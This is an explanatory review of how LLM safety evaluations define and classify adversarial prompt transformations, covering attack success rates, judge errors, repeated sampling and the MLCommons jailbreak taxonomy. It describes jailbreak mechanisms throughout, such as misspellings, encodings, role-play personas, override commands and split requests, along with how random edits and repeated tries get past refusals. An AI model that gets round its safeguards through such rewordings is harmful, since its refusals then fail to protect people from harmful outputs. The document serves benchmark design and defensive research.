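# Defining and Classifying Adversarial Prompt Transformations in Safety Evaluations of Language Models

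## Prompt transformations and the two kinds of test that use them

A prompt transformation is a rule or procedure that turns one request to a language model into a different one. Examples include misspelling a word, translating the request into another language, and recasting it as a scene in a story. Researchers who study chatbot safety take a request that a model ought to refuse, change its wording or form, and check whether the model still refuses. They call a change adversarial if, roughly, someone makes it to get an answer the model would otherwise withhold, and neutral if an ordinary user might make it without that aim. The same edit has been given both labels, though, and a model's safety score can depend on which one is used.

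### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of internet documents. This gives the model general abilities but little tendency to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in later stages of training, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers usually show the model examples of ideal answers, then reward it for responses that people prefer.

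Some of the later examples teach refusal directly. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) examines RealSafe-R1-7B, a small open model that was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. Roughly 10,000 were plainly harmful requests, and the other 5,000 were jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse to give.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares models before and after such training. The models' internal activity already distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones before the training, which did not systematically sharpen that distinction. The training mainly strengthened the next step, which turns this information into a refusal. If this holds generally, a model might answer a reworded request even though its internal activity still marks the request as harmful.

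NIST describes two weaknesses in safety training that a change of wording can exploit. First, a request may differ from everything in the safety examples but still make sense to the model, because its general training covered far more. Translating a request into a less common language can have this effect. Second, a request may bring the model's tendency to follow instructions into conflict with its tendency to refuse, as role-play does.

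Developers can also put safeguards around the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts these by where they act. An input filter screens the request before the model sees it, and an output filter checks the finished response. Between the two, developers can add standing safety instructions or intervene while the model is writing. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes an output filter in which several small classifiers use the model's internal activity to rate the response, which goes out only if more than half of them rate it safe. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell which of these safeguards produced it.

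Refusals also take different forms. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) lists a flat "I can't help you with that", a change of subject, a request for clarification that avoids the question, and a referral to professional help. A test that searches only for apologies will miss some of these refusals.

### How a safety test runs

The test starts from a seed prompt, the original and unmodified request. Call it $q$. The tester applies a transformation $T$ and gets the changed prompt:

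$$q' = T(q)$$

The model $M$ receives $q'$ and returns a response $r = M(q')$. A judge $J$, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, then decides whether the response is unsafe. The value of $J(r, q)$ is 1 if the response supplies the harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. The judge compares the response with $q$, not $q'$, because, according to Xu and colleagues, the transformation may alter the text so much that the changed prompt no longer clearly shows what the asker wanted.

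*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same set-up and includes the special case of a transformation that changes nothing, $T(q) = q$. Running the test with this transformation gives the baseline rate of unsafe answers to the seeds as written.

The headline number is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as having produced the harmful answer sought. With $n$ seeds and one attempt for each, it is

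$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(T(q_i)),\, q_i\big)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show that published success rates often measure different things. Many studies make several attempts per seed and count the seed as a success if any attempt works. In one comparison, researchers reported a rate of 89% for their own method, which had 392 responses per seed to choose from, and 31% for a rival method, which had one. If a seed has a 1% chance of yielding a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified seeds to an older Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the seeds.

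The seed prompts can also be at fault. Those prompts came from a set of 160 written for an earlier study to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied; seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The earlier study reported baseline success rates of 31% to 52% on the full set, but these are less alarming given that the set includes harmless questions, which a model has no reason to refuse.

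The choice of judge can also affect the results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two judges from different model families. They agreed closely on over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, but differed substantially on harmful compliance. Partial refusals are hard to classify, and so are responses that open with a safety warning and then answer the request.

A judge's mistakes needn't cancel out when testers compare two models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $h$ the share of real successes the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures it wrongly flags, the expected result is

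$$E[\text{ASR}] = h\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. On the first model's responses, the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes but mislabels 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second model's responses, it correctly identifies 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues use a case with these same results to argue that studies should report judge errors separately for each model and each attack.

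### One request, five changes

A harmless request shows what the transformations themselves do.

| Change | The request afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the seed prompt) | How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton tablecloth? |
| Typo | How do I get a red wine stian out of a cotton tablecloth? |
| Paraphrase | What is the best way to remove red wine from a cotton tablecloth? |
| New formatting | Stain: red wine. Fabric: cotton tablecloth. Needed: removal steps. |
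| Translation | Comment enlever une tache de vin rouge d'une nappe en coton ? |
| Fictional frame | In my short story, a waiter saves a cotton tablecloth from a red wine stain. How does he do it? |

Someone running a robustness test expects the same cleaning advice for every version of the prompt. The answer to the translated prompt should be in French, and the answer to the last one might include a waiter. If the typo leads to worse advice, the model has failed, because a typo shouldn't matter.

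Someone running a jailbreak test would replace the tablecloth prompt with a request that the model refuses, apply the same five changes, and see whether the model answers any of the changed versions. The response should again stay the same, but here it is a refusal. The two tests therefore have much the same structure, but they differ in their seeds and in the consequences of a failure. Testers also tend to choose the changes differently, since a robustness tester wants changes that users really make, whereas a jailbreak tester wants whichever change gets the model to answer.

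### Robustness tests and the word "adversarial"

Robustness tests of language software are older than chatbot jailbreaks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests such software by its behaviour, as engineers test other programs. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that leaves the correct label alone and expects the program's prediction to stay the same. For example, a program that rates sentiment should give a tweet complaining about an airline the same rating after two neighbouring letters are swapped. Five such programs, three of them commercial, failed on between 3.8% and 10.4% of the typo cases. In a directional test, the change should push the output a certain way. Adding an insult, for instance, should not make a tweet's rating more positive. Both kinds of test require the tester to know how the answers before and after the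 change should relate, but not which answer is right.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large Stanford benchmark better known as HELM, applied invariance tests to large language models. It used natural and fairly mild changes, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings, which it called "benign corruptions", and scored each model on its worst result across the versions of a question. The HELM team treated adversarial robustness as a separate property and did not measure it, because that requires sending the model many queries and adapting them to find the most damaging change, which was not feasible at the benchmark's scale. On this view, a misspelling from a ready-made list is not adversarial, even if it causes an error.

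PromptBench, which followed in 2023, made no such distinction. In the paper, now titled *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated 4,788 altered prompts and tested models with them on eight kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. They measured task performance, not refusal. They called every altered prompt "adversarial", whether it imitated a user's mistake or an attacker's work, and admitted to "a slight abuse of terminology". Their stated aim was to simulate ordinary users' errors and phrasing, and at least 85% of participants in a human study found the prompts acceptable.

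Zhu and colleagues adapted seven existing attack algorithms to find the permitted edit that raises a model's total error the most. Replacing words with synonyms or similar words did the most harm. The two algorithms that did this lowered performance by 31% and 33% on average, compared with 17% and 21% for the two that introduced typos. These figures are for 2023 models, and they measure the damage done by algorithms that search for weak spots, which is probably more than a careless typist would cause.

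One of the seven methods, named after CheckList, adds random strings of characters to the end of a prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly added random web addresses and user names to tweets in 2020, as an invariance test to see whether a prediction would stay the same. By 2023, this kind of transformation was being used as an attack.

*PromptBench* (2023), a software library released that December, kept the label and reports results under "adversarial prompt robustness". *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, discusses the benchmark in a section on attacks and calls adversarial prompts "a significant threat". That finding comes from tests that put typos and synonyms in instructions for tasks like grading film reviews, but a reader could easily take it for a finding about jailbreaks.

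Jailbreak researchers count everyday edits as attacks. NIST's list of jailbreak techniques includes synonym swapping and translation. Xu and colleagues describe a class of attacks consisting of "harmless textual edits", such as extra spaces or a different word order.

Safety benchmarks now often combine several kinds of prompt. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a later project from the Stanford group, combines five benchmarks. One has 100 plainly unsafe requests, another uses 321 unsafe prompts to measure how well jailbreaks work, and a third mixes 450 safe and unsafe prompts, partly to detect models that refuse too much. Language models do most of the judging.

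### Hazards, attacks and prompt injection

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hazard in a prompt from the attack. The hazard is the category of harm the prompt asks for, such as violent crime or privacy violation, and the attack is the mechanism meant to bring about the harmful response. The two vary independently, since a fictional frame can be put around a request from any hazard category. A harmful question in plain words presents a hazard without an attack, while the example of the waiter and his tablecloth has the form of a common attack but asks for nothing harmful.

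People also confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the safeguards. In a typical prompt injection, an innocent user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant obeys an instruction that somebody else has hidden in the page. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison recalls coining "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text, by analogy with SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases. He regrets that many people now use the term for jailbreaks. Willison (2024) is an earlier blog post about the difference.

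Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. According to SC Media, a trade publication, the software security organisation OWASP treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. NIST once did the same, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy defines a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack" that the system's main user carries out, and it defines prompt injection separately. This arrangement is more useful for classifying prompt transformations because a seed prompt and its variants all come from the user.

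### Why the label matters

The designer of a jailbreak benchmark must decide which prompts belong to the baseline and which to the attack. In a hypothetical example with equal numbers of prompts in each group, a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the original seed prompts, 11% of the versions with typos and paraphrases, and 25% of the versions with fictional frames. One designer treats every change as an attack and reports a rise from 5% to 18%. Another treats typos and paraphrases as ordinary variation, includes them in the baseline with the seeds, and reports a rise from 8% to 25%. A third leaves them out and reports a rise from 5% to 25%. The apparent effect of the attacks is therefore 13, 17 or 20 percentage points, depending on how the same responses are grouped. This choice matters mainly because ordinary rewording affects refusals.

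Researchers have distinguished adversarial from neutral transformations by purpose, form or effect. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". A definition by form uses the kind of change made to the text, regardless of the writer's intent. NIST defines the related term "adversarial example" by effect, as a modified input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior". A PromptBench typo that makes a model get a sum wrong is neutral by purpose and looks neutral in form, but it is adversarial by effect.

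## Definitions by purpose: prompts written or searched for to defeat safeguards

Under a definition by purpose, whether a misspelling is adversarial depends on why the writer made it. Suppose two people send a chatbot the same harmful request with the same misspelled word. If one typed carelessly and the other misspelled the word after a refusal, hoping to get the request through, only the second misspelling is adversarial.

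The best argument for this view is that only one of the two people is searching for a misspelling that works. The careless typist sends whatever came out, so such slips across many users are a rough sample of the mistakes people make, and a developer can sensibly ask how often they matter on average. If the other person's first misspelling fails, they keep trying others until something works. An average is little help against that person, because the developer needs to know how well the best available change works. NIST draws the same boundary in its taxonomy, leaving out flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use".

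A definition by purpose also lets a tester count failed attacks. To calculate an attack success rate, the tester has to know which prompts are attacks before seeing the responses. If a change counted as adversarial only when it succeeded, every success rate would be 100%. A list of suspect forms would solve this problem too, but someone would have to revise it whenever a new trick appeared, and it would classify every innocent use of a listed form as an attack.

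### How MLCommons and NIST word it

MLCommons, an association that develops shared benchmarks for the AI industry, has defined "jailbreak" three times since October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) gave the first definition, for version 0.5 of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) revised it for version 0.7, which set out a method and a classification of attacks but no scores. Maple and colleagues reworded it again for version 1.0, the first complete run of the benchmark.

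| Source | What a jailbreak is | Word for purpose | What it is meant to get past | What it is meant to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, version 0.5 | "user-provided input" | "intended" | "safety constraints" | "otherwise restricted behaviors" |
| Maple and colleagues, version 0.7 | "user-authored, inference-time prompt" | "intended" | "safety constraints" | "otherwise restricted model behaviors" |
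| Maple and colleagues, version 1.0 | "a prompt" | "crafted" | "those safeguards" | "outputs that the system would normally refuse to provide" |
| NIST, 2025 | "direct prompting attack" | "intended" | "restrictions placed on model outputs" | not specified; enabling misuse is an example |

All four definitions depend on purpose, but small differences in wording affect what they cover. Read literally, "user-authored" would exclude someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum, since that person provided the prompt without writing it. MLCommons is very unlikely to have intended this, because version 0.7 covers widely circulated templates. The word "crafted" in version 1.0 avoids the problem because it refers to the purpose for which the prompt was made, regardless of who sends it.

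Definitions also differ in whose intention counts. Goel and colleagues took their framing from a draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology. The draft describes jailbreaking as getting a system "to do something that its developers did not intend for it to do". On that sentence alone, a typo that stopped the model from refusing might count as a jailbreak, because the developers didn't intend that result. Goel and colleagues based their definition on the user's intention instead.

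All four definitions concern the user's intent to get around a restriction, and none requires the withheld answer to be harmful. If a model refuses an innocent question and the user rewords it to get an answer, the user is trying to get past a safeguard, so under a strict reading the reworded question is a jailbreak. A harmful question asked in plain words is not a jailbreak, even if the user intends harm. NIST has a practical reason to separate circumvention from harm. Because the same techniques work across many kinds of misuse, it can classify them without specifying what a developer is trying to prevent.

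### Where purpose enters the MLCommons benchmark

For version 0.7, Maple and colleagues built a classification of attack mechanisms from a search of research published between 2015 and 2025, supplemented by online collections of attacks. They excluded studies that involved "benign noise without adversarial intent" but kept typos, paraphrases and synonyms if the study presented them as ways of defeating a model. If two studies used identical misspellings, one could therefore be included and the other excluded because the researchers stated different purposes.

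This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it limits what anyone can conclude from it about ordinary variation. The prevalence figures for each mechanism describe how often it appeared in the material Maple and colleagues collected, which leaves out much of the work on accidental noise. The figures therefore can't show how often the same edits end refusals by chance.

Purpose determines which transformations the benchmark includes, but it plays almost no part after that. Maple and colleagues sort the attacks by how each one manipulates the prompt and explicitly reject categorizing them by attacker intent. The scoring, which comes from MLCommons' general safety benchmark AILuminate, depends only on whether the response is unsafe, regardless of whether the prompt was benign or adversarial.

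In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues measure baseline safety on unmodified seed prompts and jailbreak resistance on seeds that an adversarial technique has transformed. An ordinary rewording, or a seed with a careless typo, has no obvious place in this comparison because it is neither unmodified nor the product of an adversarial technique. Version 0.7 was looser and let safety evaluation use "ordinary or minimally adversarial prompts". That phrase fits poorly with a definition by purpose, since it isn't clear what it would mean to intend to circumvent a safeguard only minimally.

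### The same text from two people

The main objection to definitions by purpose is that intention cannot be reliably inferred from a prompt. If a careless typist and an attacker send the same characters under the same conditions, the model receives the same $q'$ and is equally likely to give an unsafe answer. A judge reading the exchange can only guess which of them sent it. Intention is clearer in some prompts, such as a page of instructions telling a chatbot to play a character with no rules. It is harder to infer from typos, paraphrases and translations, which are also the cases where testers most need a definition.

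A benchmark usually involves no attacker who intends to defeat the model's safeguards. The tester wants a measurement and may be pleased when the model refuses. NIST's glossary describes red teaming, the practice of probing a system for weaknesses, as a structured effort "often adopting adversarial methods". The methods are adversarial even if the people using them work for the developer.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate the adversary. Their version 1.0 assumes an adversary who can send one prompt and see the response, with no access to the model's internals. They develop no new attacks, but implement techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. In the benchmark, a technique therefore counts as adversarial because someone originally devised it to get past a model, perhaps one quite unlike the model being tested.

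### Looking for a search instead of an intention

A defender of the purpose-based view can reply that an auditor can apply the definition without knowing the tester's motives. Someone searching for a prompt that defeats a model repeatedly changes the prompt, looks at the response, and keeps or discards the change. If the tester records these steps, the auditor can check them.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, supplied a useful vocabulary for this. TextAttack is an open-source toolkit for attacking language software, and it builds every attack from four components:

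- The **goal function** determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded.
- The **constraints** reject changed texts that stray too far from the original, for instance by breaking its grammar or altering its meaning.
- The **transformation** generates possible changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
- The **search method** queries the model repeatedly and selects the most promising changes.

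Their opening example is a sentence from a film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" made the classifier rate it negative with 100% confidence. The change was an attack because an algorithm had tried substitutions against this classifier and kept one that fooled it. The word "spotless" is not hostile in itself, and a human editor might have made the same change for variety.

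In symbols, let $C(q)$ be the set of changed prompts that the transformation can produce from a seed $q$ and that the constraints allow. Let $G$ be the goal function, equal to 1 when the output counts as a success. The attack searches for a prompt $q^*$ such that

$$q^* \in C(q) \quad \text{and} \quad G(M(q^*)) = 1$$

The model $M$ appears only in the second condition. Without that condition, the definition describes a way of producing varied text, which Morris and colleagues also offer in the same toolkit. Their data augmentation feature enlarges a small dataset by applying the transformations and constraints to its training examples. It may swap the same synonyms within the same limits as an attack, but it doesn't choose them for their effect on a model. On this account, an edit becomes part of an attack when someone selects it because it succeeds against the model.

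Results in the TextAttack paper suggest how much the other components matter. Morris and colleagues ran two typo-based attacks on a small sentiment classifier with 77% accuracy on unaltered text. Both attacks could insert or delete characters and swap neighbouring ones, though their other edits differed slightly. Accuracy fell to 23% under one attack and 59% under the other. The attacks also differed in how much text they could change and how they searched. Because the typos were so similar, those differences probably explain much of the gap.

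*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, adopts the scheme's four components and treats every attack on a text as a search under constraints. *EasyJailbreak* (2024) makes a similar division for attacks on chatbots. A "mutator" changes a prompt that the model has rejected, a "constraint" discards changed prompts that are off topic, and a "selector" picks the best candidates to develop further. One of the mutators is translation, which is not an attack by itself.

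This approach classifies the typos in HELM as neutral, because nobody searched for damaging ones, and those in PromptBench as adversarial, because attack algorithms selected them. The algorithms' goal function counted wrong answers instead of unsafe ones. PromptBench's recorded procedure is a better guide to what its figures measure than its stated aim of simulating ordinary users, which would suggest that the typos were neutral.

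The reply depends on the quality of the records. Goel and colleagues list what an auditor would need, including the prompts, responses, timestamps, model versions and attack settings. Maple and colleagues want later versions of the benchmark to generate attacks with "verified and auditable code". For version 1.0, they keep these materials but show them only to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, because publishing them would release working attacks and let developers train against the test. A member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations, but readers without access cannot check the details.

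Handwritten jailbreaks are harder to check. Their writers may well have discarded a dozen drafts, but they seldom keep a log of them. An auditor therefore has to rely on the prompt's content or origin, and the original objection still partly applies.

### Static and dynamic attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls an attack dynamic if it repeatedly changes a prompt against a live target, using the target's responses or internal workings to find a version that succeeds. An attack without such a loop is static.

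Using a language model to write an attack does not make it dynamic. If a second model rewrites a request once, without seeing how the target responds, the result is static. A fixed follow-up message that the tester sends whatever the target said first is also static, even though the exchange has two turns. Timm and colleagues left dynamic attacks out of their first edition mainly because each one needs its own search, and they had many requests and models to test.

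A static attack, in which nobody revises the prompts during the test, can still be adversarial in purpose. The techniques in the FAR.AI catalogue come largely from research papers, code repositories and forums where people share ways of defeating safeguards. Timm and colleagues usually adapted these techniques rather than copying them, reasoning that companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

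"Static" prompts can still be selected. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of techniques and had an experienced red-teamer specify 500 more, based on a sense of what tends to work. They then screened the combinations in three stages, starting with a small sample of requests, and a combination advanced against a given model only if it worked often enough. The target's responses determined which combinations were kept but never changed the combinations themselves. The FAR.AI rule therefore concerns only revision, while TextAttack's search method also covers selection.

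The rule also depends on the target, so the same text can be classified differently for different models. NIST notes that attackers can search for a damaging string of text on an open model, whose internals they can inspect, and then use it against a closed one. The attack is dynamic against the first model but static against the second if the attacker sends the finished string unchanged. An auditor who examined only the second test would find no search, so the records need to cover where a prompt came from as well as what the tester did with it.

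### What repeated tries do to a weak edit

Selection can turn a nearly harmless edit into an effective attack. Suppose a random edit defeats a refusal 1% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts at one seed, the chance that at least one of 100 independent edits succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A user who makes one typo has a 1% chance of getting the harmful answer, whereas someone prepared to make 100 has a 63% chance, even though the edits may be of exactly the same kind. This supports defining adversarial prompts by purpose, because the whole difference comes from the second person's persistence.

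The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same 1% chance of success. Real requests vary in how likely they are to succeed. If half of a set of harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, a single try still succeeds 1% of the time on average. But after 100 tries at each request, only 43% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, and more tries can't raise that figure above 50%. Averaging over unequal requests always gives a lower success rate for repeated tries than the simple formula does, because many of the extra tries go to requests that have already succeeded or almost never will.

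Researchers have tried to describe the resulting curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from earlier findings that success averaged over many prompts follows a power law. In this pattern, $-\log(\text{ASR}_k)$, where $\text{ASR}_k$ is the average success rate after $k$ tries, shrinks roughly as a negative power of $k$. This is slower than the exponential approach to certainty that the simple formula predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that averaging over unequal prompts can produce power laws, but finds that jailbreak success doesn't follow a clean one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents the unknown chance of success with a statistical distribution. The 63% is best read as an illustration of how selection works, not as a forecast for any real model.

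Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful answers, then 100 refusals have the same 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly sent unchanged harmful requests. The measured success rate was 100% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases and 50% with a language model that evaluated the answers, while the researchers' own informal review suggested 42%.

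Even the lowest of those figures is a problem for defining an adversarial *transformation* by the search behind it, because the requests were unmodified seed prompts. A person who keeps resending the same prompt until the model complies is trying to defeat a safeguard and is selecting for success, but hasn't changed the prompt.

### Random edits as an attack

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas by making very simple random changes to harmful requests and sending them to 17 models, most of them small open ones. Some changes added a string of random characters. Others altered, inserted or deleted characters throughout the request. Each request got 25 separate changes, and the model's responses did not influence the next change. Under FAR.AI's later rule, this is a static attack.

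Vega and colleagues attribute the edits to an imaginary "malicious user" with few resources and little skill. But they took the character-level edits from a 2019 study of machine translation, in which other researchers trained systems on artificial typos to help them handle real ones. Five years later, the same edits were an attack because the researchers had a different purpose and counted different things.

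Vega and colleagues counted success over all 25 tries. To keep the judge's errors from adding up, they required the share of flagged responses to exceed a threshold, which they set separately for each type of edit with the help of human ratings of 1,220 examples. When the models were set to always give the same response to the same prompt, random edits raised the success rate by as much as 11 to 21 percentage points on three families of safety-trained models. The scattered character changes, which look most like typos, generally raised it more than the added strings did.

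That comparison gave the unedited request only one effective try, since repeating it would have produced the same response. Vega and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the models' responses varied at random and the unedited requests also had 25 tries. In this test, random edits tended to lower the success rate, although deleting characters still helped against some models. Much of the original gain probably came from having 25 different responses to choose from, which the edits mainly served to produce.

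## Definitions by form: the MLCommons classification of attack mechanisms

A benchmark designer needs to sort attacks by form, meaning by what each one changes in the prompt, to choose which attacks to run and to report which ones worked. A misspelled request, a request written in code and a request disguised as a scene in a story may all have the same aim, but each changes the prompt in a different way.

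Maple and colleagues built such a classification for version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and kept it unchanged in version 1.0. It is a tree whose root covers jailbreaks that fit in a single message. The root divides into four families, the families into eight categories, and the categories into seventeen leaves, each representing one mechanism.

### Why sort attacks by mechanism?

In version 0.5, MLCommons grouped its attacks under loose descriptive labels. According to Maple and colleagues, people who used the results then had trouble working out which kinds of manipulation a model resisted, and couldn't tell whether a model that failed on one hazard would fail on others when an attacker used the same trick.

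Without fixed categories, a score can also change simply because the mix of attacks has changed. If a share $w_m$ of the attacks uses mechanism $m$, and those attacks succeed at a rate $\text{ASR}_m$, the overall attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_m w_m\,\text{ASR}_m$$

Suppose a model never answers encoded requests but answers 60% of role-play attacks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the attack success rate is 30%. If the benchmark's next release has 80% encoded requests and 20% role-play, the rate falls to 12%, although the model hasn't changed. Maple and colleagues warn about such false improvements and add that informal collections of attacks tend to contain too much role-play and other well-publicised styles. MLCommons raised a similar problem in its announcement of version 0.7, where it pointed out that organisations comparing results may be testing different sets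 of attacks without realising it.

Many older classifications sort attacks by something other than the change to the prompt. Risk-based frameworks, which Maple and colleagues say include those of OWASP and NIST, start from the potential harm, such as a data leak. This is useful for audits and for explaining risks to non-technical people. But an encoded request and a role-play request can both fall under a heading like "policy evasion", so a developer can't tell from the failure rate for that heading which defence to repair.

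Other frameworks sort attacks by the part of the system they target or the stage of its life cycle at which they happen. These frameworks help a company decide which team should fix a problem. However, they cover jailbreak prompts alongside poisoned training data and insecure servers, even though each needs different tests.

The criticism of risk-based frameworks only partly fits the current ones. NIST's list of jailbreak techniques, for example, includes changes to a prompt such as synonym swapping. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) describe OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection as organised by where the text enters a system, how the attack spreads and how the attacker encodes it. Still, they agree that the field lacks a common vocabulary. They surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set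 of attack categories.

### The six requirements

Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that a benchmark can use, and matched each one to a failure it should prevent.

| Requirement | What it demands | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only scope | Every attack is a single message to a finished model | The benchmark mixes jailbreaks with poisoned training data and attacks on tools, so nobody can tell whether the prompt caused a failure |
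| Mechanism first | The top level sorts by how a prompt gets past safeguards | One outcome label covers both rewording and encoding, which hides the defence that failed |
| One leaf per attack | Each prompt has exactly one place | Some prompts count more than once, which inflates coverage and spoils comparisons between releases |
| One splitting rule per node | Each branch divides on a single criterion | Some levels divide by intent and others by format, so a new attack fits in several places |
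| Runnable examples | Concrete prompts exist for every category | Testers can't build a test from a vague category such as "indirect reasoning abuse" |
| Broad coverage | The tree includes all the main kinds of attack | The benchmark concentrates on role-play and misses the causes of many real failures |

The rules on leaves and splitting are partly meant to keep the tree stable. Researchers can add a leaf for a new technique without changing what the existing branches mean, so prompts from earlier releases keep their classifications. Researchers can then use a benchmark to compare a model's resistance to encoded requests, for example, from one year to the next.

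Maple and colleagues scored eight earlier prompt-focused schemes against these requirements. The highest-scoring of the eight, with three out of six, was the scheme in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 50 jailbreak strategies into seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. That paper too criticises some taxonomies for emphasising risks at the expense of techniques. The MLCommons taxonomy scored six out of six, but the people who built it also wrote the requirements and did the scoring. The comparison mostly shows that earlier researchers weren't trying to build a benchmark of this kind.

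Whether the tree meets the last requirement is also debatable. Maple and colleagues list translation among the attacks a taxonomy should cover but exclude multilingual attacks from their scope, so a translated request has no obvious leaf. This may be a sensible limit for a benchmark that starts from English prompts, but it is a large gap in a list of the main ways to change a prompt.

### Four families and eight categories

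**Perturbation** keeps the request but changes its spelling or wording. A filter that searches for particular words may miss a misspelled one. A misspelling also changes how the text divides into tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes. The model can often still interpret the request correctly.

**Encoding Abuse** keeps the wording of a request but changes how the prompt represents it. For example, an attacker might write the request in a computer encoding, add invisible characters, or put the request inside a structured data format.

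**Overt Carriers** use plain language, either to tell the model openly to set aside its rules or to give it a character to play who supposedly has none.

**Composition and Ordering** covers attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together. Each sentence may look unremarkable by itself, so a safeguard that checks the prompt piece by piece can miss the harmful request.

Each family has two categories. The descriptions below draw on Maple and colleagues for version 0.7 and on Damianakis and Psounis, who list the lower branches of the tree to compare it with their own scheme.

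| Family | Category | What the attacker does to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain perturbations | Edits the spelling, spacing or wording of one request by hand |
| Perturbation | Transfer text perturbations | Adds text or rewords the request using changes that an automated process or long trial and error has found to work widely |
| Encoding Abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Changes the characters or code that represent the request |
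| Encoding Abuse | Wrappers and schemas | Puts the request in a structured format, or surrounds it with padding |
| Overt Carriers | Direct override patterns | Adds commands that claim to cancel the model's rules |
| Overt Carriers | Role-play and template jailbreaks | Gives the model a persona, or gives the request an innocent pretext |
| Composition and Ordering | Context framing and deception | Sets the request within a harmless-looking story, document or task |
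| Composition and Ordering | Fragment assembly | Splits or shuffles the request, or mixes it with harmless text |

Some distinctions between categories are subtle. Replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet is a Perturbation, whereas inserting an invisible character is Encoding Abuse. Both changes use Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and both can stop a filter from recognising a word. The taxonomy separates them because the lookalike counts as a change to the visible text and the invisible character as a change to the underlying representation.

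### How MLCommons built the tree

Maple and colleagues adapted a method that information systems researchers use to build taxonomies. They first settled on the question every division had to help answer, which was how an attacker manipulates a single prompt to make a model break its safety rules. They wanted the branches to differ in mechanism and ruled out divisions by attacker intent, type of harm or system component.

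They then ran their search in four research databases. After removing duplicates, they screened titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full. They excluded sources not written in English. They were collecting reusable kinds of attack, so a hundred prompts built from the same template would count as one kind.

The MLCommons security group can also admit an attack that quickly becomes prominent, if it agrees that the attack has had substantial press coverage, has spread rapidly among practitioners or has attracted interest from outside standards or benchmarking bodies. This is reasonable, because jailbreaks often appear online well before anyone publishes a paper about them. But it gives publicity some influence over the collection, which is part of what Maple and colleagues object to in informal collections. They record attacks admitted this way separately so that readers can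 tell them from the main literature sample.

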